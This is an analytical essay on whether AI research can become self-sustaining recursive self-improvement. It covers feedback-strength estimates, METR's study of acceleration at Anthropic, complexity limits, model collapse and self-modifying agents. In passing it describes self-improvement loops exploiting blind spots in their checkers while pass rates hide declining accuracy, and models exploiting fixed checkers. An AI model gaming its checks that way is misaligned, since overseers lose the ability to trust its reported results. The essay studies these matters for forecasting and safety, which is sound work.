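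Past growth doesn't settle the question either, because companies increased their staff and their chips together. Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid this problem in 2025 by looking at relative prices. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will spend a larger share of its budget on chips, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will spend a smaller share. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. A company might also buy more chips because larger models need larger experiments, which would look like substitution in the data even though it is closer to the opposite.

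Experiments certainly account for a large share of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. They suggest that a company could measure the bottleneck by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. An easier method would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. One weakness of this method, as the table shows, is that managers would have to distinguish a speed-up of 1.5 from one of 1.3. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the two cases better, though few managers have any experience of such an increase.

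The 2026 models treat bottlenecks as links in the feedback loop that weaken, which can turn an acceleration into what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%. Further improvements to it can never bring the reduction above 50%, so the feedback fades unless AI learns to improve the other process too. A low limit on improvement has the same effect. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most become twice as fast.

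The newer models also include the economic loop, in which AI's earnings pay for more chips and data, and this loop pushes the other way. Davidson and colleagues worked out how to combine such loops when several quantities feed one another. As an invented example, suppose that 1% more software efficiency speeds up software progress by 0.6% and chip purchases by 0.5%, while 1% more chips speeds up software progress by 0.9% and chip purchases by 0.2%. Neither quantity sustains itself alone, since 0.6 and 0.2 are both below 1. But if software efficiency rises by 1% and chips by 0.56%, software progress speeds up by 1.1% and chip purchases by 0.61%. Each speeds up by about 1.1 times the percentage it grew, so the combined system accelerates with a strength of 1.1.

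The estimate of 0.59 excludes these loops. Cunningham and colleagues expected them to be slower than the software loop, because building data centres takes longer than changing code. If the software loop stayed at 0.59, the economic channels would need to add 0.41 to reach the threshold. Nobody has good data on their contribution either, because current revenue covers only part of the hardware spending, and investors pay for much of it based on what they expect.

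### Naam's case that the loop is weak

Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use. He expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of other technologies and to outdo people wherever a program can check the answers, as in formal mathematics and parts of coding. He doubts that this will extend to AI research as a whole.

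His most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The longest tasks at which they succeeded 80% of the time took a person about 15 minutes. That figure covers the first seven months of 2026, and July alone was about the same. If a project consisted of ten such tasks, each with an independent 86% chance of success, the model would complete all ten only 22% of the time unless something caught its mistakes.

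Benchmarks give much longer times. Naam used a rule of thumb to convert ECI scores into task lengths and got about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the research figure. He acknowledges that the tasks differ. Other evidence also suggests that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes to their code that passed a popular coding benchmark's tests.

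This is good evidence against fully autonomous research in 2026, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, which also includes help that people have to supervise. An assistant that fails on one task in seven can still save a researcher most of a day if the failures are easy to spot. OpenAI's 15-minute figure could reflect a large speed-up or hardly any, depending on how much time its staff spent checking and repairing the work.

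Anthropic's figures have the same ambiguity. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of the year. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that Claude also collaborated on about 90% of the work, and that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time. Naam points out that the data contain no cases of AI completing the work autonomously. If the 26% had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's effect on the other 74% could easily be larger, but the share of work it leads does not measure that effect.

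### METR's study of Anthropic

Studying the pace of progress directly avoids that problem, and METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and headcount, records of how much code each team produced, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews.

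The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model had earlier given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

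The confidence interval does not account for every choice METR had to make. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration came from an unusually poor starting point.

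Overall, most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much. METR also listed reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, including the possibility that AI would take over more research tasks.

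METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Staff surveys do little to support this guess. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said about an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the company's.

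METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data that might stop progress in the following 12 months, and found no significant ones. This counts against the view that a shortage of chips for experiments was about to limit progress. But METR changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and was not confident in its final view. A twofold speed-up is also too small to show how much a bottleneck would matter at a tenfold or hundredfold speed-up.

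Few outsiders can check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by noting that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose that they relied on the missing evidence. It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the two questions that matter most for the loop, namely how much AI contributed and whether anything would hold it back.

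Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help others go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

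Anthropic's earlier reports are a reason to want outside checks. In May, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported the claims about automated research in its February risk report, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of that document, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, although its central estimate was slightly below 2 and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

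### How much of the speed-up AI caused

Tadepalli gave the most specific reply to METR on 28 November. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute for training, but research also uses compute for experiments. Tadepalli argued that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Some of the acceleration then comes from those chips, and AI's share falls from 80% to less than half.

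His formula gives a rough idea of why. If AI multiplies research labour by some factor and the company multiplies its experimental compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%. Tadepalli says that his result doesn't depend on this formula, and he concludes that governments could slow an acceleration by restricting research compute.

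Crediting AI for those chips too is fair, since nobody would have bought them without it, but doing so changes the forecast. A company can add AI labour by copying software, but it has to buy chips and wait for them. A speed-up that needs both can continue only as fast as the hardware arrives, or as fast as better software lets researchers do more with the hardware they have.

Others read METR's findings as a sign that the loop was about to close. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the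 "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The threshold sets when the company must take extra precautions, and Anthropic could have crossed it even if the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

### Why a doubled rate does not show a runaway

A loop below the threshold can double the rate of progress and hold it there. If people and chips keep growing at their old rates, a loop of strength S eventually multiplies the growth of capability by 1/(1 − S), by the same sum that gave the multiplier 1/(1 − r). A strength of 0.5 doubles growth, and 0.67 triples it. The table puts the estimates on this scale. The entries for METR and Tadepalli are calculated by attributing to AI their estimated shares of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9 and assuming that growth has already settled.

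| Estimate | Strength of the loop | Speed-up from AI once growth settles |
|---|---|---|
| Naam, loop 10 times too weak | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Naam, loop 5 times too weak | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Tadepalli, AI's share below 50% | below 0.31 | below 1.45 |
| METR, AI's share 80% | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 9% per ECI point | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| Threshold | 1 | never settles |

On this reading, METR's figures are hard to reconcile with Naam's. A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak could have produced a speed-up of at most 1.25. His estimate would fit if AI's share were much smaller than METR thinks, or if the true acceleration were near the bottom of METR's range. But METR's figures don't support the idea that the loop's strength had already passed 1.

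However, growth might not have settled, in which case the same doubling is compatible with almost any feedback strength. Suppose that every year research inputs triple and training compute grows 4.5-fold, that r is 1 and λ is 0.6, and that capability is growing today at twice its old rate. The table shows later growth rates, as multiples of the old rate, for four feedback strengths. At zero strength, the doubling came from a single jump in research productivity, such as the arrival of coding agents, and later models don't raise productivity any further.

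| Years from now | Strength 0 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.8 | Strength 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 17.7 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.5 | no value |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.9 | no value |

The last column reaches infinity after about 1.3 years because this simple model has no minimum generation time, so its dates are not forecasts. In the 0.8 column, progress goes from twice to three and a half times the old rate within a year, but the loop is still below the threshold, and progress eventually levels off at five times the old rate. A second doubling would therefore rule out a one-off jump, but it would not show that the loop sustains itself.

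Strengths of 0.8 and 1.1 differ in how progress responds when the inputs stop growing. If the company in the example froze its staff and its chips today, software progress would slow by about 31% over the next year at a strength of 0.8, but speed up by 29% at 1.1. No company is likely to try this on purpose, but shortages of power or capital could create a rough version of the test by slowing the growth of compute. If progress kept accelerating through such a slowdown, that would be strong evidence that the feedback strength had passed 1.

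Without a slowdown, outsiders would have to correct for the inputs, using figures that companies have not published. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth of software efficiency inside each company, how research spending is divided among staff, data, experiments and running AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. The first two would narrow the estimates of r, which now range from 0.37 to 3.32. Regular measurements of how much each new model speeds up research would then show whether the return per ECI point was climbing from 9% towards the threshold that r implies. The measurements would have to include work that is hard to grade, because a loop can pass 1 on well-specified tasks and stall on the rest.

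## The compression analogy: can a closed loop add to its own intelligence?

Compressing a file that has already been compressed saves almost nothing. Some critics of recursive self-improvement argue that software has a similar limit when it improves itself in a closed loop, with no new data, tests or corrections from outside. They think such a loop starts with a limited stock of possible improvements and soon uses it up. METR's measurements at Anthropic can't show whether they are right, because the company keeps supplying its models with people's ideas, new data and test results.

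### Why a file cannot keep shrinking

Counting is enough to show that no program can shorten every file, as Might explains in *Impossibly good compression*. A file of n bits is a row of n zeros and ones, so there are 2^n such files. The number of shorter files, including the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1

No lossless compression program can shorten every n-bit file, because there are 2^n such files and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones. With three bits, for example, there are eight files and only seven shorter ones. A program that shortened them all would have to turn at least two into the same shorter file, and nobody could then tell which of the two to restore. Fewer than one n-bit file in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

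Real compressors work because the files people keep are full of patterns, such as the common words in a text. A good compressor removes the patterns it can detect. It can't distinguish the remaining data from random data, so a second pass doesn't make the file any smaller.

This proof doesn't carry over to software that improves itself. It depends on recovering the original file, whereas nobody needs to reconstruct an old program from its improved successor. It also covers every possible file, while a self-improving system needs only one chain of programs that works. A stronger version of the analogy is based on a program's information content instead of its length.

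### Complexity over many generations

The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x and stops. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages.

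Source code and the numbers in a trained neural network are strings too. Suppose that a program P prints its successor Q without receiving any input. Anyone who can write down P can then get Q by running it, so

K(Q) ≤ K(P) + c

where c is the length of the extra instruction to run P. Repeating the step n times seems to allow a gain of n times c, but the true limit is far lower. To print the nth successor, it is enough to have P, the number n and an instruction to repeat the step n times. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so apart from a smaller term for marking where n ends,

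K(P_n) ≤ K(P) + log₂ n + a constant

A million generations can add about 20 bits, which is less than the word "the" takes up in an ordinary text file (24 bits). A billion generations can add about 30.

### Mahoney's paper

The programmer Matt Mahoney tried to turn this into a theory of self-improvement. In June 2008 he asked a mailing list, in *Is there a model for RSI?*, whether anyone had a working model of agents that make themselves more intelligent without an outside test. He listed arguments against the idea, including that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, cannot output a machine of greater complexity. Three months later he circulated a draft paper with definitions and a program that he called "rather trivial".

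Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, summarises the definitions. A goal is a function that scores every possible output. A program has that goal if, after some point, more running time never lowers its score and always raises it eventually. One program improves on another, roughly speaking, if both have the same goal and the newer one scores higher in the same running time. A recursively self-improving program starts an infinite chain in which each program prints a successor that improves on it.

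A toy example satisfies these definitions. Let the goal be to print a large number. Given t steps, program i prints the number i × t, and on request it prints program i + 1. The thousandth program scores a thousand times as high as the first, and the chain never ends. But the programs differ only in the value of i, so their complexity grows only as fast as the number of digits in i.

Mahoney proved that complexity in any such chain grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Yampolskiy takes this to imply that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice. In the toy example, however, the score rises without limit while the complexity barely grows, so a limit on complexity limits improvement only if the goal requires complexity.

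Mahoney also had trouble saying what made his programs self-improving. Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, objected that there is no real distinction in a computer between a program and its data, so a program that rewrites itself does nothing that an ordinary program couldn't. Mahoney agreed that his definitions did not separate the two. He proposed instead that self-improvement must use no information that was unavailable at the start. That excluded machine learning, human education and evolution. It would also exclude what AI companies do, since they train on new data and test against the world. The logarithmic limit applies only to closed loops, so it does not apply to their work.

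### Whether a better program has to be more complex

In 2023, a Twitter user called Anton argued that a more intelligent program must be more complex. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the argument and answers it. Anton defined intelligence as the ability to predict the world correctly, and argued that a better predictor must be more complex because it has to express more of the world's complexity. Since no program can print a program more complex than itself, Anton concluded, none can print a better predictor than itself.

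The post rejects the inference that a better reasoner must be more complex. Ideal reasoning from evidence might need only a short program, whereas a flawed reasoner can make elaborate mistakes that take a long program to reproduce. A commenter gave the example of two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred points on the path and draws straight lines between them. The other makes better predictions by calculating a parabola from the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity. If each number takes 20 bits, the stored points need at least 2,000 bits and the numbers for the parabola need about 100.

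Another commenter offered a more charitable reading, in which the first program is already the shortest that predicts as well as it does. A better predictor then can't be shorter, because it would also meet the first program's standard, and the first program would not be the shortest. Under this assumption, a closed loop has little room for improvement. But people are very unlikely to write the shortest program on their first attempt, and its successor might not be the shortest for its own level either. Today's AI systems, with billions of numbers fitted by trial and error, are probably far from that limit.

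### Skill from computation alone

Kolmogorov complexity also does not depend on how long a program takes to run. If an AI rewrites its code to get the same answers in half the time, the code's complexity need not rise. The variable A in the economists' equations measures this kind of improvement, so the limit on complexity does not limit A in those models.

Time matters even more for a program that learns. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out, it used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are simple to describe. A commenter on the LessWrong post compared AlphaZero after one game of practice with AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games. The source code for the two differs by a few characters, so their Kolmogorov complexity is almost the same, but the second is a stronger opponent without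 any further training.

A version of the measure with a time limit captures the difference. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) uses K^r(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within r steps. If r is large enough to cover all 10²⁰ games, a short program can print the trained network by replaying its training. If r allows only a second of computing, the shortest program probably has to contain most of the network. Training stores the results of a great deal of computation in a form that can be used quickly, and a closed loop can do this without breaking the limit on K.

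In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it limits ability in practice. He imagines a short program that simulates evolution through 10⁴⁴ organisms, roughly the number that have ever lived on Earth, and then prints the winner. The winner's complexity is no greater than the program's. Random changes to the simulated genes would raise the complexity enormously without making the organisms any better. His most extreme case is a 400-bit program that simulates a universe containing a civilisation far more advanced than ours. The complexity of that civilisation would still be 400 bits.

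That example requires more computing power than anyone could build, so it shows only that such a gain is consistent with the theorem. AlphaZero is better evidence because it exists, but its loop contained a perfect test that most software lacks, since the rules of the game determined who had won.

### What a closed loop cannot learn

Despite these replies, the argument still holds for facts about the world that do not follow from what the system already knows, such as the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run. If someone tosses a coin in another room, the system cannot work out how it landed by thinking longer or by designing a more intelligent successor. Mahoney estimated that a human brain can learn about 10⁹ bits of knowledge and that its genetic instructions contain about 10⁷ bits. On those numbers, at least 99% of what a person can know has to come from outside the genome.

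Mathematics also sets a limit. The Busy Beaver problem is to find the longest time that any simple machine of a given size can run before stopping. The answers grow so fast that no single program can compute all of them. Yudkowsky agrees that a mind without senses should never solve the problem for machines with 100 internal states. He adds that looking at the stars wouldn't help either, so this limit isn't specific to closed loops.

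Everything that a system could work out from what it has, but hasn't yet, lies between these limits. For example, an AI that knows the axioms of mathematics doesn't instantly know everything that follows from them. Self-improvement could add a great deal here, but the theorem doesn't determine how much, or whether a particular method of self-improvement will find any of it. Whether a method works has to be tested by experiment.

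### Models trained on their own output

In the simplest closed loop, a language model writes text that is used to train its successor. Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known study of this in 2024 and called the result model collapse. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a degenerative process in which successive models gradually forget the original data and lose its diversity. Zenil's *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (2026) reports that Shumailov and colleagues found it in simple statistical models, language models and image generators. The rarest cases, in the tails of the distribution, disappeared first. Researchers had earlier seen something similar in image generators that learned to produce only a few kinds of picture, which were enough to fool the program judging them.

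Sampling alone can cause a loss of diversity. Suppose each model learns from N samples of its predecessor's output and copies their frequencies exactly. A phrase that makes up one part in N of the output has a 37% chance of not appearing in the samples, and if it doesn't appear, no later model will produce it. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random samples differ, falls on average by a fraction 1/N per round. It halves in 69 rounds when N = 100 and in 693 rounds when N = 1,000. Eventually only one phrase is left, and this is a fixed point because the next model has nothing else to learn from.

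Zenil proves more generally that if a model trains only on its own output, its expected entropy, a measure of diversity, falls each round. The proof assumes that the model can memorise its sample, so the result is a better guide to the direction of change than to its speed. At N = 1 billion, the phrase-copying model would take 693 million rounds to lose half its diversity, though it would lose many rare phrases almost at once.

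Zenil also applies the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. If each model learns about the world only through its predecessor's output, it cannot contain more information about the world than its predecessor did. This limit is closely related to the one on Kolmogorov complexity, and neither prevents a system from becoming much better at chess or algebra, which it can do without new information about the world.

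### Keeping the original data

Mixing in real data changes the outcome. In Zenil's model, a share α of each training set is real and the rest comes from the latest model. If P is the distribution of the real data and Q_t is the distribution of the current model's output, the next model trains on

αP + (1 − α)Q_t

With unlimited data and a model that can fit anything, the gap between Q and P is multiplied by 1 − α every round, so the real data are an attractor for any fixed α above zero. With limited data, each round also adds a random error. Zenil shows that the real data pull the model back towards the truth, and that without this pull the errors build up as a random walk.

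The table shows this for models that learn a single number, the average of some quantity in the real data. It gives the typical error as a multiple of the first model's error. The first three loops replace their training data every round. The last one starts with one batch of real data and never discards anything, and each new model adds an equal batch of its own output for later models to train on.

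| Round | No real data after the first round | 1% real data each round | 10% real data each round | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The loop that keeps all its data receives no new real data after the first round. By round 1,000, real data make up only 0.1% of its training set, but its error has almost stopped growing. Each new batch is a smaller share of the training set, so in round n it shifts the average only 1/n as far as it would alone. The squared errors add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

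This matters for Zenil's main claim, that collapse is inevitable once the share of real data falls towards zero. In his model, all the artificial data comes from the latest system, and the noise doesn't shrink over time. If developers keep old data and let the training set grow, the real share can fall towards zero without a collapse, but each round of training takes more computing power.

Other researchers use "collapse" in a milder sense, to mean that a larger training set stops improving the model. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, cite a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny fraction of artificial data can cause this. For example, if 1% of the data comes from a model whose average is wrong by ten units, the learned average will be wrong by a tenth of a unit however much data there is. The model plateaus, but it doesn't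 get worse from one round to the next.

None of the loops in the table does better than its first model. Keeping the original data prevents decline but doesn't improve the model. The usual training objective rewards a model for matching its training data, and a model already matches its own output perfectly. To get better, the loop has to change what goes into the training set.

### Checking an answer and finding one

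Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm that the result is 8,633 takes a few seconds with pencil and paper, while finding those two factors takes much longer. For numbers hundreds of digits long, checking is still quick, but no known method finds the factors in a practical time on an ordinary computer. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between how well a system recognises good answers and how well it produces them.

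Someone who cannot factor large numbers can still test whether a machine can, because checking factors is easier than finding them. This answers another argument on Mahoney's 2008 list, that an agent able to test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. The argument has more force for abilities that nobody knows how to test, such as good judgement in research.

A loop can use the gap by having a model produce many answers, keeping those that pass a check and training the next model on them. Zenil describes this as reweighting. If the check keeps an answer x with probability w(x), the new training distribution is proportional to w(x) times the old one. If the check accepts a fraction a of right answers and b of wrong ones, and each new model reproduces its training distribution, the odds of a right answer are multiplied by a/b every round. Accuracy then follows the S-shaped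 logistic curve from the equation with a ceiling, which here is 100%.

The table starts with a model that is right 30% of the time. The weak checker accepts 55% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The good checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The last column uses the good checker with a blind spot: 1% of the first model's answers are wrong in a way that the checker accepts 99% of the time.

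| Round | Weak checker | Good checker | Good checker with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 32% | 79% | 77% |
| 3 | 36% | 99.7% | 95% |
| 10 | 53% | 100% | 92% |
| 20 | 74% | 100% | 82% |
| 50 | 98% | 100% | 20% |

Even with the weak checker, the loop eventually reaches high accuracy, as long as the checker's errors are random. The blind spot is much more damaging, because the loop selects for the answers most likely to pass the check. Accuracy rises above 95% and then falls to 20%, but the pass rate keeps rising and hides the decline.

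This arithmetic is limited because the check can only select from what the model already produces. If the model never finds a right answer to some problem, there is nothing to keep, and progress on that problem depends on what the model learns from easier ones or on giving it more attempts.

The evidence on language models that check their own work is mostly discouraging. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model criticises its answer and rewrites it. Zhang and colleagues report that the improvement levels off after a few rounds. They also cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, in which models without outside feedback could not reliably correct their own reasoning and often did worse after revising it. In another experiment, models often failed to repair an answer even after the researchers showed them where the mistake was. These studies used models that are now two or three years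 old, and newer models may have a wider gap between how well they check answers and how well they produce them.

Zenil accepts that a perfect check can support self-improvement where formal rules decide what is correct, as in a board game. He argues that open-ended tasks have no such check. A learned checker collapses as the model does if it trains on the model's output, and the model can exploit a checker that stays fixed. In a revised version of his paper, he says that self-improvement depends on whether a proposed design survives a test whose outcome "is not fixed by the model's own current beliefs". This claim is much weaker than saying self-improvement is impossible, and developers of self-modifying agents have tried to provide such a test.

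### Agents that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the original design for such an agent, could rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the change would be beneficial. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement. Developers have therefore replaced proofs with tests, which are easier to carry out but can mislead.

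*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* describes one of the simplest designs. People supply a utility function, which scores programs, and a seed "improver", a short program that asks a language model several times for a better version of some code and returns the best one. They then run the improver on its own code. The language model stays the same, as it does for Ord's agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold.

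The Darwin Gödel Machine also changes an agent's own code, but it keeps an archive of agents instead of only the latest one, because a change that looks poor at first may lead to a better one later. Zhang and colleagues note that the system still depends on outside benchmarks and human-designed criteria. A successor, the Huxley Gödel Machine, scores an agent by the estimated long-term performance of all its descendants. This is closer to what matters for recursive self-improvement, since an agent can be good at coding but bad at producing better agents.

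DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies the same idea to algorithms. According to Wikipedia's article *Recursive self-improvement*, the system starts with an algorithm and a way of measuring performance. A language model repeatedly alters or combines algorithms, and the best results go into the next round. AlphaEvolve has made several discoveries and could optimise parts of itself. Its main limitation is that every task needs an automatic way to score the results.

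All these agents receive something from outside in every round, even if only a score. The limit on complexity doesn't apply to them, because the scores can contain information that wasn't in the original program. A score carries little information, though. If a test only reports which of 1,000 candidates was best, it supplies at most about ten bits per round.

Scores can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks of some kind and produces 100 altered copies of itself, none of them any better. If each copy attempts its own random set of 100 tasks, the best one will typically score about 62% by chance alone. A developer who kept that copy would see a gain of 12 points in one round, which would disappear on fresh tasks. A claim of self-improvement therefore needs a final test on tasks that weren't used to select the copy.

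It is also hard to choose what to test. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, and points out that nobody knows how to measure intelligence far above the human level. A fixed benchmark also has a top score. Once an agent reaches it, a better successor gets the same score as an equal one, and the loop stalls even if the agent could have improved further.

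Zhang and colleagues conclude that current self-improvement loops consistently level off, and that no deployed system has convincingly become better at improving itself. Adding an outside test has not changed this. They argue that progress stalls because the systems lack an adequate description of their own workings and so make only shallow changes. Their evidence also fits Ord's simpler explanation, that the unchanged language model limits what any rewritten scaffold can achieve.

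### Supplying harder problems

One alternative to a fixed benchmark is to make the tests harder as the agents improve. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) evolves its evaluators alongside its agents and divides the process into periods to keep the scoring stable. In self-play, language models invent problems and try to solve them. The difficulty rose automatically in AlphaZero's self-play because a stronger player is also a harder opponent, but for general reasoning, designers have to ensure that the new problems are difficult, solvable and worth learning from.

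*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) measures how much a solver could learn from invented problems. It uses epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Stronger problem-setting models generally produced problems with more to learn. But strengthening the problem-setter without also improving the solver could reduce how much there was to learn, much as a harder textbook can teach a beginner less. The experiments were preliminary and used small models, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how much a well-balanced loop could improve.

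If a model has nothing left to learn from its problems, further training still changes it. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), the training then behaves like self-distillation, in which a model trains to imitate itself. An earlier proof for an idealised case shows that repeated self-distillation progressively restricts what a model can express. A loop can therefore move from learning to the early stages of collapse without any change in its training procedure.

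Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether a system could tell in advance which problems are worth the effort. A system that looks for whatever it predicts worst will end up watching random noise, which always surprises it but from which it learns nothing. They suggest that the system look for compression progress instead, which means finding a shorter description of everything it has seen. They prove that the chance of a further breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Experiments on three simple kinds of universal computer agreed with the proof. If the same pattern holds for AI training, a long stall is a good reason to try different problems, though a late breakthrough is always possible.

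## Whether self-improving systems end in the same place

Self-improvement loops that begin with different systems might stall in different places. Some writers on AI expect self-improving systems to reach much the same end from many starting points, and describe that end as high intelligence or as one kind of agent. If they are right, forecasters can say something about how an intelligence explosion ends without knowing whose system started it.

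### What the claim needs

The ceiling K in the logistic equation and steady growth in the economists' model are both attractors. Each model defines the possible states and how they change, so anyone can check that a disturbed system returns. A claim that self-improving minds have an attractor needs a defined set of possible systems, a rule for how one turns into the next, and some evidence that a disturbed system returns. The attractor's basin also has to be wide, because an end state that only one design in a billion reaches is of little use to a forecaster.

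One number is not enough to describe a mind. Suppose a system has a capability A, which follows the logistic equation, and a goal, recorded as a number G, which nothing changes:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) and dG/dt = 0

The systems all reach the same capability, K, but their goals, G, do not converge. A system that starts with G = 3 ends with G = 3, and one that starts with G = 8 ends with G = 8. If an accident reduces a system's capability, A, it grows back to K, but if an accident changes G from 3 to 4, G stays at 4.

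### A rational agent as the destination

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on a single architecture, which comes from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of microeconomics. An agent with this architecture has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

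A standard example from economics shows why a system might move in that direction. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and pays a little each time it swaps a fruit for one it prefers. After three swaps, it has the fruit it started with and fewer resources. If every three swaps use up 1% of its remaining resources, half will be gone after 69 rounds. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove this cycle, and its new preferences will then fit a utility function.

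A system that seldom meets such trades loses little, so it is under little pressure to change, and finding the inconsistency also takes effort. The example therefore shows which way a system would change, but not how far. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a system has reached the end point, because any fixed pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to following the pattern and 0 to everything else.

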